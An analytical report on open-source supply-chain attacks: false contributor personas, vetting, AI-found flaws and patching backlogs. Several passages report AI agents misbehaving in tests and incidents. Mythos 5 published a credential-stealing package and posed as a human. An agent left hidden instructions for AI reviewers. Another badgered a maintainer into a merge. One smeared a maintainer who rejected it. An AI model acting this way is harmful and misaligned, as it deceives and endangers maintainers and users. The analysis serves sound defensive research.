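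LWN's summary of its article *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) calls the agent's motive "still a mystery", and nobody has publicly settled who was running it. Rudra treats the account as hijacked. Williamson, writing before the matter had been looked into much, assumed that the account's owner was running the agent and meant well, and advised the owner to give it less freedom.

The AI had not spent months earning the trust it used, whether somebody had hijacked the account as a shortcut to that trust or the owner was running the agent and this happened by accident.

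The Anaconda merge is in one respect stronger evidence about persuasion than the July incident, though, because a real maintainer accepted a change after correctly objecting to it. The agent only had to keep replying until the maintainer ran out of patience, and it didn't need charm or a good argument. A human volunteer answers objections in spare time, while an agent can write another page of plausible reasoning within a minute, and refuting that page takes the maintainer far more effort than the agent needed to write it.

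However, the fix was wrong rather than malicious, and maintainers may give way more easily to a suspected mistake than to suspected malware. The agent also gave itself away by being careless elsewhere. Anyone who looked through its history would have found dozens of odd actions, and Williamson had found several kinds on the first morning. Wearing people down gets code merged, but it is a poor way to earn the trust a project requires before handing over release rights.

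### Thousands of accounts that nobody had to trust

A criminal campaign known as FakeGit shows that invented accounts can spread malicious files widely without earning anyone's trust. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents tricked into recommending malicious GitHub repositories*, the security company Island linked about 6,600 accounts to roughly 7,600 malicious repositories on GitHub. The campaign peaked in April 2026. By July, files in about 200 of the repositories had been downloaded more than 14 million times, though this figure is not a count of victims.

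The operators copied existing projects and the profiles of the people who wrote them. One account's name differed from a known developer's by a single character. One repository imitated a project that 67,000 users had starred, and the copy had 63 stars, enough to look respectable at a glance. The operators seem to have regarded the accounts as disposable, since there was little more than one repository per account.

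FakeGit shows that an attacker can already fabricate 6,600 identities easily. It isn't evidence that AI can run convincing personas, because copying pages and profiles on this scale doesn't require a language model. The campaign also had no authority over any project that people already used, so each repository could infect only those who found it and chose to install what it offered.

Some of those choosing the repositories were AI systems. More than 800 of the repositories posed as add-ons for AI agents, and in Island's tests Claude Code, Gemini and ChatGPT all found malicious ones without being given a link. Asked for a free tool for shopping at Walmart, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended the same malicious repository first. Claude Code relayed a malicious repository's installation steps in one run, but in others it inspected that repository more closely and refused to recommend it.

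It is easier to create a persona that fools a coding assistant than one that fools Collin. The persona needs a tidy page and a plausible description, and the deception can take less than a minute. If developers let these assistants make more of their choices, attackers may have less reason to build trust with people.

In a separate Anthropic evaluation, Mythos 5 published a malicious package directly to PyPI, where no maintainer had to approve it. Gooding reports that the package ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it. Fifteen is a tiny number, and scanners install suspicious packages to examine them. Still, Mythos 5 got its code running on more machines this way than it did in 34.5 hours of using invented personas to persuade maintainers.

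### The missing case

Nobody has publicly documented an AI persona that held a project's trust for months for a hostile purpose.

AI agents have shown, in separate cases, many of the skills needed to run a trusted contributor persona. They have written fixes that maintainers accepted, kept up an argument under challenge, and played two people in one conversation. During the July tests, one agent left its GitHub credentials where agents working on the same challenge in separate runs could find them, and those agents took over the account. Agents also left one another working instructions in a shared repository. In principle, a persona could therefore outlast the agent that created it, though GitHub suspended this account. Mythos 5 appealed the suspension while posing as a human.

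None of these efforts showed the restraint of the people behind Jia Tan, who held the harmful code back until the persona controlled the releases. Both Mythos 5 and Astra tended to move towards the payload as soon as they had an opening, perhaps because their task rewarded quick success. An attacker who gave an agent a two-year plan and good notes might see more restraint, but nobody has published a test of this.

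The absence of a known case is also weak evidence that none exists, because a persona in its honest phase looks like a volunteer, and many volunteers now use AI to write their patches. A persona would be even harder to tell from an ordinary contributor if a human operator wrote the sensitive messages and left the rest to an agent. The section "How well do open-source communities detect a false contributor?" covers what projects can do about this.

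It is also early. If an AI persona sent its first patch on 1 July 2026, the month of AISI's incident, and followed the schedule of the xz attack, it would publish its first official release in November 2027 and its backdoor in October 2028.

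## How well do open-source communities detect a false contributor?

Open-source projects have caught several attempts to plant backdoors, but seldom through a check designed to catch them. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) reports that only luck and manual review stopped the known attempts on widely used projects. Freund's discovery of the xz backdoor owed a lot to luck, and Demir's warning in July 2026 came from manual review. Nobody knows how many backdoors have gone undetected.

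### What vetting consists of

Most projects never investigate who a newcomer is. Their maintainers review a stranger's code and consider what they know of the stranger's earlier work. They also grant rights in stages, first to suggest changes, later to merge them, and eventually to publish releases. Linux distributions then test the finished software before they ship it.

These checks are less independent than they look. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues (2025), in *ARMS*, point out that human review is inconsistent, often favours people the maintainers already know, and tends to become superficial as a project grows. A false persona that earns a good reputation may therefore get both more rights and less scrutiny.

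Most of these checks are weaker in a project with one maintainer, because nobody can give a second opinion. In *Beneath the Mask*, a study for the SANS Technology Institute, Nealon (2025) counts 29 contributors in xz's history, but for years only Collin had the authority to approve their work. She also finds that the Jia Tan account merged 24 of its own pull requests (changes proposed through GitHub) without anyone else reviewing them.

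| Check | Project with several maintainers | xz |
|---|---|---|
| Code review | Someone other than the author reads each change | Jia Tan merged 24 pull requests that nobody else had reviewed |
| Reputation | Several people compare their impressions of a newcomer | Collin had only his own impression |
| Gradual rights | Several maintainers discuss each promotion | Collin decided alone |
| Downstream checks | Distributions test each release | Distributions tested each release |

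The downstream checks, which didn't depend on Collin, turned up memory errors on Red Hat's distributions in March 2024. These errors were a warning, but testers normally treat an odd result as a bug and leave the software's developers to fix it. That is sensible when the developers are honest, but here it gave the attacker a chance to repair the backdoor.

### When an offer of help becomes a risk

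Maintaining a project can easily take more time than a volunteer has. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in March 2026 that a popular project used to get two or three bug reports a week, according to Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*. He spoke of two to eight hours of unplanned work for each, which implies 4 to 24 hours a week on bug reports alone.

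Collin maintained xz alone and unpaid, and many people may depend on his work without knowing it. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (Enyedi, 2026) cites a count of nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages that depend on xz directly or indirectly.

Turning down a competent helper hurts an overworked maintainer immediately, because the backlog grows, users complain, and the helper may not come back. Accepting the help nearly always works out. If one offer in a thousand comes from an attacker, a maintainer who accepts them all will be right 999 times. But most of the harm from the one bad offer falls on people downstream who had no say in the decision, so a reasonable choice for the maintainer can still be a bad one for everybody else.

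Speed is not much of a warning sign either, because honest handovers can happen faster than the one at xz. In another project that Nealon examined, an honest newcomer who had met the maintainer in person began merging unreviewed changes two months after first contributing and soon became the principal maintainer. Jia Tan took ten months to reach the same point.

### The Minnesota patches

The best-known experiment on whether reviewers catch deliberate flaws tested only three flawed patches. In August 2020 Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, of the University of Minnesota, sent patches under invented names to Linux kernel developers. They called such patches "hypocrite commits" because each appeared to improve the software while making it less safe.

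Wu and Lu (2020) explain in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* that each patch in their study changed fewer than five lines and fixed a real minor bug, but also supplied the missing condition for a security flaw. As soon as a maintainer approved a patch, the researchers planned to point out the flaw, ask the maintainer not to use the patch and offer a correct one.

*Re: Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Cook, 2021) quotes a list by the Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board of five patches sent under false identities. According to LWN, one was an ordinary fix sent from a false account by mistake, and another was meant to be flawed but turned out to be correct. Maintainers accepted none of the remaining three, though not always because they had spotted the planted bug.

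That result is weak evidence that review works. Reviewers who accepted 63% of such patches would still reject three in a row about 5% of the time. The researchers had also promised to step in before anyone merged a flawed patch, so the number of patches reviewers were ready to approve would be a more useful measure, but Wu and Lu don't report it.

The aftermath accidentally produced better evidence. Kernel developers re-reviewed patches they had accepted in earlier years from University of Minnesota addresses, which people had written in good faith. LWN reports that 42 of the 190 patches (22%) were bad, although maintainers across the kernel had approved them all. Many of the mistakes may have been harmless, and LWN expects most developers to have a lower rate. The figure also doesn't measure what share of bad patches gets through review, because nobody counted the ones reviewers had rejected.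 But the kernel has far more reviewers than xz had, and they still approved dozens of faulty changes from a single university.

A planted flaw can look just like a mistake, so finding one may not expose a false contributor. The reviewer will usually explain the problem and ask for a corrected version, and the attacker can then apologise and carry on contributing.

The kernel developers also mistook an honest contributor for a false one, even though they had judged his code correctly. On 6 April 2021 Aditya Pakki, another Minnesota researcher, sent a faulty patch. According to LWN, one developer questioned it the next day and another rejected it the day after. Two weeks later Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, accused the university of submitting patches it knew to be invalid. He was wrong about Pakki's patch, which came from an experimental bug-finding tool.

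The re-review took a lot of work. According to a reader's comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the board thanked 85 developers for taking part. TechRadar's *Linux review board says rogue researchers did not successfully insert buggy patches* reports that the reviewers found none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel.

The dispute over ethics had begun months earlier, in late 2020, when a group of security professionals and academics wrote to the conference that had accepted the paper. In their letter, *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, they objected that the study had experimented on people, namely the open-source developers. Wu and Lu replied that they had studied a process, not individuals. They had not asked the university's ethics board beforehand, but it later agreed that the work was not human research.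 They apologised for wasting maintainers' time.

LWN's readers disagreed about whether the study was ethical. One of the academics who had first complained wrote that wasting people's time counts as harm, and that university researchers need either consent or independent oversight. Another reader called the comparison with medical experiments absurd, because companies send fake phishing emails to their staff without asking each person. Someone replied that a senior manager approves those tests. The researchers withdrew the paper, and the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) apologised for an "inappropriately designed" project.

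The critics were right about consent, but few researchers will now want to repeat the experiment on a larger scale, so defenders may continue to have little evidence of how real reviewers handle deliberate flaws. Researchers could still run such a test if a project's leaders agreed and its reviewers accepted in advance that some patches might be fake.

### Looking for personas in the records

A contributor's whole history might reveal more about their intentions than a single patch does. Nealon gathered the public records of about 20 projects that systemd uses directly or indirectly, including xz. She loaded them into a database that stores the links between people, changes and projects, then wrote two searches based on what Jia Tan had done.

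One search was for people who had merged their own changes, without anyone else's review, soon after joining. It began with 40 of the 1,996 people who had submitted pull requests. Nealon dropped those who had waited two years or more to do so, those who had joined over four years ago, and a few odd cases, which left four. The other search was for people who had written more than 5% of a project's changes while being present for less than 20% of its history, and it also ended with four. Jia Tan and one honest contributor appeared in both lists.

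| Person | Time to first unreviewed self-merge | Share of changes, and of project history | What Nealon found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia Tan | 10 months | 17.4%, in 12.5% | The xz attacker |
| Contributor A | 2 months | 6.9%, in 4.7% | Took over after meeting the former maintainer |
| Contributor B | 7 months | Not flagged | Had contributed for years under another email address |
| Contributor C | 20 months | Not flagged | Shares an employer's email domain with the maintainer |
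| Contributor D | Not flagged | 7.2%, in 16.7% | Company email address, listed as a maintainer |
| Contributor E | Not flagged | 18.4%, in 18.3% | Known long-term contributor, listed as a maintainer |

The searches therefore found one attacker and five honest people. Catching Jia Tan is weak evidence that the searches work, because Nealon designed them around that persona's behaviour and adjusted some of the limits after seeing the results. The five false alarms are more informative. They came from about 20 projects, or one for every four. At that rate, screening the roughly 4,050 critical repositories that have a recently active maintainer would flag about 1,000 honest people. If those repositories also had ten false personas and the searches caught them all, only about one alert in a hundred would point to an attacker.

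Checking everyone flagged might still be worthwhile. If it took an hour to clear each person, 1,000 alerts would be half a year's work for one employee. A foundation could pay for that, but it would be too much work for a volunteer. The search for unreviewed merges would also have flagged Jia Tan in December 2022, about 14 months before the first backdoored release.

It is less clear what an investigator would have concluded then. Nealon cleared several people partly because they had a company email address or their project listed them as maintainers. Jia Tan had no known employer, but that is true of many honest volunteers, and Collin already trusted the persona. An investigator might have recommended that someone else review Jia Tan's changes, which would have been useful even without proof of bad intent.

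Welsh and colleagues propose watching more kinds of behaviour at once. They combined xz's code history with its mailing list and bug reports to measure how central each author was to the project, when people worked and how friendly their messages were. Jia Tan's influence on the code peaked around the time of the malicious changes, but any honest new maintainer would become more central too. The persona had also sent harmless code at unusual hours, so timing alone wouldn't have singled out the malicious changes. The paper sets out a research plan based on one attack and doesn't measure false alarms.

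It does have the practical advantage that an alert would lead to closer testing of the code the person had touched, so a false alarm would use some computing time instead of putting an innocent volunteer under suspicion.

In a talk on two other detectors of this kind, Shreya Shree sums up the difficulty: "Anomaly is not maliciousness." She says unusual behaviour remains a useful signal even once attackers know what normal looks like, but only to help decide where a person should look, and never on its own.

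Attackers who know that projects watch for contributors who rise quickly can rise more slowly. This takes an AI little extra work, but the delay makes the attack less valuable. In the formula from the section on patience, with a hazard of 0.2, each extra year removes about 26% of the remaining value for an attacker with low urgency and 70% for one with high urgency. Watching for fast risers could therefore deter an attacker in a hurry even if it never caught anyone.

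### Scoring reputation

Kalu and colleagues propose giving each contributor a security score based on seven signals from the person's record, such as how quickly they have fixed security flaws. The system would adjust the score for how widely people use the software, how long the person has been active and how well connected they are. A low score would lead to extra safeguards, such as review by two people. Newcomers with little history would face further checks instead of being turned away.

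A proposed system for scoring open-source contributors would, its designers expect, have rated Jia Tan badly, because the account was new and had little public history. They are probably right about 2021. But by 2024, when the danger was greatest, the persona had spent more than two years on xz and had become central to it, and both would have raised its score. Nobody has tested the system yet, so it is unclear whether its other signals would have made up for this.

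Kalu and colleagues exclude stolen accounts. In July 2018 an attacker used a maintainer's stolen login to publish malicious updates to ESLint, a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. The maintainer hadn't turned on two-factor authentication, a second check at login. A good reputation makes such an account more valuable to a thief. Most shortcuts rely on this kind of stolen authority, so better vetting of newcomers would not have prevented 16 of the 18 compromises in the survey of 2024 and 2025 cases.

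### Checking who someone is

Debian goes further than most projects in checking its own members. People who want to become Debian developers normally meet existing ones, who check an identity document and then sign the newcomer's cryptographic key to confirm that it belongs to that person. This check doesn't cover the people who write the many thousands of programs that Debian packages, and Jia Tan was one of those people.

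Of all the checks that projects use, meeting contributors in person would probably most hinder an attacker that relies on running many personas at once. An AI could write under a hundred names but couldn't attend the meetings itself, and a person who attended several under different names might be recognised. A state could send an officer or hire a stand-in, as North Korea's false IT workers show, but each extra person costs money and might reveal the scheme. An AI working secretly for its own ends would need a human accomplice for every persona.

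Checking identities in person would also exclude many honest people. Some live too far away or can't afford to travel. Others contribute under a pseudonym because their government or employer might object, or because they want privacy. Nealon warns that people can have legitimate reasons to use an alias or have almost no presence elsewhere on the web, and that caution shouldn't drive them away. A volunteer project that demanded a passport from everyone who sent a patch would soon receive fewer patches and might also lose maintainers.

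Projects could limit the damage by asking for identification only when someone is about to gain the right to publish releases. In the xz case, that would have meant one meeting, or a video call with a document check, in late 2022. Video is a weaker test now that software can imitate faces and voices, and criminals can buy or steal real identity documents.

Enyedi describes Sigstore, a signing service that issues short-lived keys to people who log in and records each signature in a public log. The log shows which account published a release, which can help expose a forgery. The backdoored xz release would have passed this check, because the person who published it was authorized to do so. Enyedi wants human experts to certify reusable software components before other people or AI tools build with them. This would provide the second opinion that lone maintainers lack, but he lists large-scale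 certification among the unsolved problems.

Judging contributors by their country is a poor substitute for knowing who they are. In *Better Analyzing Foreign Adversary Threats to Open-Source Software* (2025), the security firm Margin Research urges analysts to go beyond counting contributions by country. The time zone attached to a change can hint at the contributor's country, but it is easy to fake, and such evidence misled Colomar about Jia Tan.

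Vouching does not require official documents. A newcomer can contribute only after someone the project already trusts vouches for them, and a project may also accept vouches from people whom other projects trust. Pseudonymous contributors can therefore join if someone knows their work. Vouching would have stopped the agent of July 2026, whose accounts were days old and supported only by each other.

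Vouching would not have stopped Jia Tan. From mid-2022 Collin would gladly have vouched for the persona, and projects that trusted his word would have accepted it. Vouching can spread one maintainer's mistake to others. It works well against many strangers arriving at once, but much less well against a single patient attacker.

### The flood of AI-written reports

Open-source projects now hear from many strangers at once, most of whom aren't attackers. Axios reports that some projects receive hundreds of bug reports at a time, many written and sent by AI agents. It partly blames OpenClaw, which lets almost anyone set up an agent to find and report flaws. By Robinson's figures, checking 200 reports would take 400 to 1,600 hours, or 10 to 40 weeks of full-time work.

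Daniel Stenberg, who maintains curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the security reports it received in 2025 were legitimate. If each report took two to eight hours to read, the project would have spent at least 40 to 160 hours for every real flaw. The true figure is probably lower, because experienced maintainers can dismiss the worst reports quickly, but Stenberg says that others take a long time to disprove. He stopped paying rewards for reported flaws. A month later, he began accepting reports again through HackerOne, a company that handles them for many organisations, but still without rewards.

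Many of the people behind these reports can't answer questions about them. Robinson sees this as a sign that they rely on AI to find the flaws or have automated the whole process. Maintainers could once judge a stranger partly by asking follow-up questions, since someone who understood the code could answer them. A capable model can now answer them well too, so maintainers learn less about the person this way.

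Maintainers have become warier as a result. Some ban anyone who submits bad AI-generated reports. In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's contribution because the project wasn't accepting any from agents. The agent then reportedly published a blog post accusing him of ego and insecurity, and apologised the next day. After a few experiences like that, a maintainer is likely to be less trusting of unknown accounts, which makes a false persona's early months harder.

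But the same flood of reports makes good help more valuable. A newcomer who politely and correctly sorted the real reports from the false ones would be doing the work that exhausted maintainers most want to hand over. The people behind Jia Tan apparently had to invent impatient users to put pressure on Collin, but by 2026 a maintainer could face worse pressure without any attacker creating it.

Which effect is stronger probably depends on the size of the project. According to Axios, the flood of reports has so far hit the most popular projects, which have more people to handle it and less need for help from strangers. James Ranson, who maintains a smaller project called Trickster, said that he and others were "all just praying" not to be next. If the reports reach projects like his, a lone maintainer will have less time to check newcomers and more reason to accept their help.

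## Does defenders' use of AI close one route faster than the other?

Some of the AI-written reports that wear maintainers out describe real flaws, and once users have installed the fix, attackers can never use that flaw as a zero-day. AI offers no comparable way to remove a false contributor. So far, AI has reduced the supply of unknown flaws fastest in software whose owners can pay people to fix them, while in volunteer projects the findings pile up. Automated checks on new packages work better against thieves than against patient insiders.

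### Finding flaws and fixing them

DARPA, a US military research agency, ran a two-year contest for systems that find and patch flaws without human help. For the 2025 final, the organisers planted 63 flaws in real software. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the seven teams' systems together found 54 (86%) and patched 43 (68%). The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%. In the final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

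The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. CyberScoop reports that all 11 were in Java programs. The systems patched none of the six real flaws in C, the main language used to write xz and the Linux kernel, though they had done about equally well on planted flaws in both languages.

The contest is also relevant to supply-chain attacks because those 63 flaws were planted deliberately. The Minnesota researchers hid flaws in useful patches, and a tool that finds most planted flaws would make that tactic riskier for an attacker. It might do less against a backdoor like the one in xz, which was mostly hidden in files disguised as test data and didn't depend on a programming mistake.

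Google has used AI on both its own code and other people's. Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* describes flaws that Google's Big Sleep system found in programs such as FFmpeg. By October 2025, Google DeepMind had used another tool, CodeMender, to contribute 72 fixes to open-source projects over six months (Google DeepMind, 2025). The numbers for Google's own browser are much larger. *Google AI Supercharges Chrome Security, Fixing 1,072 Bugs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two Chrome releases, more than in the previous 23 combined. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Claude Mythos Preview.

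Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws with Mythos models, has been far less successful at getting volunteer projects to fix flaws than at finding them. A May 2026 post on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) quotes Anthropic's count at the time, which was 1,596 flaws disclosed to 281 projects and 97 patched. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time allowed for a fix; some projects fix flaws without announcing it; and maintainers were so overloaded that some asked for the reports to come more slowly.

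The first reason has since weakened. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, and Anthropic had marked 217 of them as fixed. Over the previous eight weeks, the ledger had gained 11,813 findings and only 15 fixes.

| Effort | Flaws | Fixed | Who had to fix them |
|---|---|---|---|
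| DARPA final, planted flaws | 54 found | 43 | The competing systems |
| DARPA final, real flaws | 18 found | 11 | The competing systems |
| Firefox 150 | 271 found | 271 | Mozilla |
| Glasswing, open source, May 2026 | 1,596 disclosed | 97 | Mostly volunteers |
| Glasswing ledger, November 2026 | 7,349 made public | 217 | Mostly volunteers |

VulnCheck's description of the result as "a staggering failure" is too harsh if it means 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings, because the ledger includes findings that Anthropic hasn't yet reported to anyone who could fix them. The 217 is also probably an undercount, since VulnCheck has traced 442 CVEs (numbered public flaws) to Anthropic, and a CVE usually comes with a fix. But even 442 fixes would be only 6% of the findings made public.

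Duplicates in the ledger jumped from 2 to 1,670. In the notes to its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of its own, so the jump is weak evidence of how often outsiders find the same flaw. VulnCheck, however, reads it as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws first, which would matter a good deal because attackers might be among them.

Checking the findings is slow too. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that people had reviewed about 6,000 of 29,000 candidate flaws, and that Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 such reports didn't describe vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity, and had yet to judge the other nine.

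### Why more findings can help attackers for a time

A flaw that only a defender knows about does little harm. The danger rises when the patch comes out, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions to see what the maintainer changed. Finding a flaw this way takes much less effort than finding it from scratch, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs* (2026). The article describes a system from the security firm Palo Alto Networks that reported 14,090 flaws in 3,915 open-source projects within two months. The company hasn't named any of the projects, so outsiders can't check the count. It also estimates that organisations take 55 days on average to install a patch.

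The number of flaws made public each month doubled in 2026, from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security. A doubling can disproportionately hurt organisations that are slow to patch. Suppose a company receives 100 relevant patches a month and can install 80, so its backlog grows by 20 a month. If the flow doubles to 200 and the same staff can still install only 80, the backlog grows by 120 a month, six times as fast.

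The flaws that AI finds also tend to be useful to attackers. Google judged that half of the flaws probably found by AI let an attacker run code on a machine remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Its researchers attribute much of this difference to people's tendency to have AI examine the most sensitive code.

Attackers don't seem to have made much use of the flaws Glasswing has disclosed yet. VulnCheck knows of two that have been exploited, out of 442. At the overall rate Google found for 2026, about one in a group that size would be exploited. The two firms count differently, and attackers may have used other Glasswing flaws without anyone noticing.

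AI could also shorten this dangerous period by writing the patches, but the evidence for this is mixed. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious and complicated flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. Some passed the tests but left the underlying fault in place. The researchers work for 1Password, which sells security software, and they picked hard cases, so their results don't necessarily conflict with DARPA's. But the results suggest that a skilled person still has to read each patch, which takes up the same limited time needed for reading the reports.

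### Catching a corrupted release

The checks on new packages are meant to detect signs of tampering in a new version before many people install it, rather than mistakes in software that people already use.

Registries and security firms run automated scanners that check new releases for suspicious behaviour, such as collecting passwords as soon as the program is installed. One scanning service flagged the corrupted Cline release after only 14 minutes. But nobody can calculate a detection rate from the known cases, because the number of malicious releases that scanners missed is unknown.

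Controlled tests avoid this problem. *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (Qu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested static analysis, which examines code without running it, on 1,070 malicious add-ons for AI coding agents and found that it caught 90.7% of them. The researchers generated the add-ons themselves, so the rate may not carry over to npm or PyPI packages. A scanner with a high detection rate can also leave defenders with many false alarms to check. If ten of 100,000 new releases are malicious, a scanner that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will raise about nine real alarms and 1,000 false ones.

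Another check compares the published package with the project's public source code. It works well against an attacker who has stolen a publishing key but can't alter the source, because the two won't match. It could also have given a hint in the xz case, since part of the code that activated the backdoor was only in the release files. But xz's release files normally contained generated material that wasn't in the repository, so a mismatch would not have seemed strange. Jia Tan also controlled both the repository and the releases, and an attacker in that position can make them match.

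The simplest defence is to wait before installing new releases. A company can set its tools to refuse any version less than, say, seven days old, in the hope that somebody else will find any problem first. If corrupted releases go undiscovered for m days on average, and the risk of discovery is the same every day, the share still undiscovered after d days is e^(−d/m). About one in a thousand would outlast a seven-day wait if the average were one day, but 81% would if it were 34 days, the time the xz backdoor lasted.

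A seven-day wait before installing new releases would have kept out the corrupted versions of Cline and LiteLLM, which were gone within hours, but not the event-stream and xz backdoors, which went undetected for longer than a week. It would not have helped with polyfill.io either, because websites fetched that script afresh each time and had no version to wait for. Waiting also works only if someone examines the release in the meantime. Freund found the xz backdoor because he was running a version of Debian that takes new software early. If everyone waited, only scanners and paid researchers would be left to find such attacks.

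All these checks work best against shortcuts, especially the use of a stolen key and malware that steals from everyone at once. They are much less effective against an attacker who has already earned a project's trust and can stay quiet for a month.

Delaying updates also makes direct exploitation easier. Attackers exploited the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure, so a company that delayed every update by a week would have been open to attack for at least three days. Companies can exempt security fixes from the delay, but then somebody has to confirm that an urgent fix is genuine.

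### Weaknesses that the new tools bring

Developers increasingly let AI agents choose and install packages. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports measurements by the firm Bloom Security at dozens of organisations. On a typical computer, agents installed about 70 packages a month, and on a developer's machine the number could approach 350. These figures exclude the packages' own dependencies. They suggest that much code now arrives without a person having looked at it, though Bloom sells protection against this risk and nobody else seems to have checked its numbers.

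Agents can also act on malicious material they find. In tests by Qu and colleagues, between 11.6% and 33.5% of the poisoned add-ons got past the safeguards, depending on the model and the software around it. FakeGit, an earlier campaign of copied GitHub projects, showed that popular assistants would recommend malicious repositories unprompted.

AI reviewers can also be misled by the text they read. Unlike a compiler, a language model reads a program's comments, along with the documentation and the discussion around a change, all of which may come from the person whose work it is checking. During AISI's July 2026 tests, an agent left hidden instructions aimed at such reviewers, and the Cline compromise began with an AI agent that read bug reports from strangers. If thousands of projects rely on the same reviewer, text that misleads it in one project may mislead it in all of them. An AI review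 is therefore safer as an extra check than as a replacement for a human one, and safer still if the reviewer has no access to passwords or publishing rights.

New protections can have their own flaws. Stolen publishing keys have caused many compromises, so npm introduced Trusted Publishing, which lets a project's build pipeline prove its identity to the registry without a stored key. Adebayo reports that the system identified a project by its repository's name instead of the repository's permanent ID. Names can change hands, so in some circumstances the registry could have authenticated the wrong party. Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October 2026, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

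The possible reach was modest. The vulnerable packages had been downloaded about 10 million times in total, while axios alone is downloaded about 100 million times a week. But an attacker could exploit the flaw without stealing a password or building a trusted persona, and it was in a system that registries recommend as the safer choice.

AI tools also add ordinary flaws that attackers can exploit directly. Google tracked 2,076 flaws in AI-related software between January 2025 and August 2026, more than 1,500 of them disclosed in 2026. Only a handful have been confirmed as exploited so far, including one in LiteLLM.

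### Would fewer flaws push attackers towards abusing trust?

If defenders' use of AI makes unknown flaws scarce, attackers who depend on them might turn to corrupting software instead. They would do so only if abusing trust were easier than switching to other software whose flaws haven't been fixed. A gang that can no longer break into one company's file-transfer product will probably try another company's product before it spends two years posing as a volunteer developer.

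Good evidence that attackers switch routes would come from tracking the same groups over time. It would show a group losing access to flaws in a product that AI had helped clean up, then moving its staff and money into package attacks, while groups with less well-defended targets carried on as before. Counts of each kind of attack can't show whether attackers switched, because AI could make both routes easier and both counts could rise.

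The 2026 figures don't show even the first condition. Google saw attackers use more zero-days per month than in 2025. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports 22 in August alone, twice the year's monthly average. Without August, the average was about nine, still slightly above 2025's average of eight. The number of exploited flaws that Google rates as high risk rose from 28 in all of 2025 to 75 in the first eight months of 2026. But these data end too early to reflect much of the large clean-ups, and a shortage would presumably appear first in products like Chrome and Firefox.

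A North Korean group corrupted debug and chalk in September 2025, and Google attributed no zero-days to the country that year. This is the most suggestive case of displacement, but it can't have been a reaction to Glasswing, which began seven months later. If displacement does happen, it will probably affect spies first, because they want access to particular well-defended organisations and may have no easier way in.

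Defenders' search for flaws could also make it easier for attackers to abuse maintainers' trust, even if what attackers want doesn't change. The website of Akrites, an industry effort to coordinate fixes, warns that five people can report the same flaw in a popular library in one week, each describing it differently. Such reports add to the flood that already makes it hard for maintainers to turn down a stranger's help.

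### Who pays for the defence

Companies fix their own code much faster than volunteers do. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning product for businesses, customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says patching was slower in its open-source work largely because it had to report flaws to volunteers, while companies can assign their own staff to fix them.

Companies can also buy fixes for open-source software. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat run a programme called Lightwell, which repairs the older versions of libraries that customers still use. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that the programme has $5 billion and 20,000 engineers behind it. Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Lightwell has fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in Java libraries. Red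 Hat says it passes relevant fixes back to the projects, but people outside the programme have to wait for the public release. IBM and Red Hat haven't named the libraries or the flaws, so those people can't tell whether they are at risk.

Volunteer projects depend on donations. In March, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, AWS, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* says the money should help maintainers get fixes out as well as find flaws. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) reports $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing and promises another $35 million in credits for Anthropic's models. All seven teams in DARPA's contest also agreed to release their systems as open source, though anyone who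 runs them must still pay for the AI models they use.

The grants, donations and credits total at most $51.5 million, since some of the $4 million may already be in the March total. That is about 1% of the sum behind Lightwell. Spread over the roughly 4,050 critical repositories with a recently active maintainer, it would be about $12,700 each. Two-thirds of the total is credits, which pay for more searching and draft patches but don't give maintainers more time to check the results.

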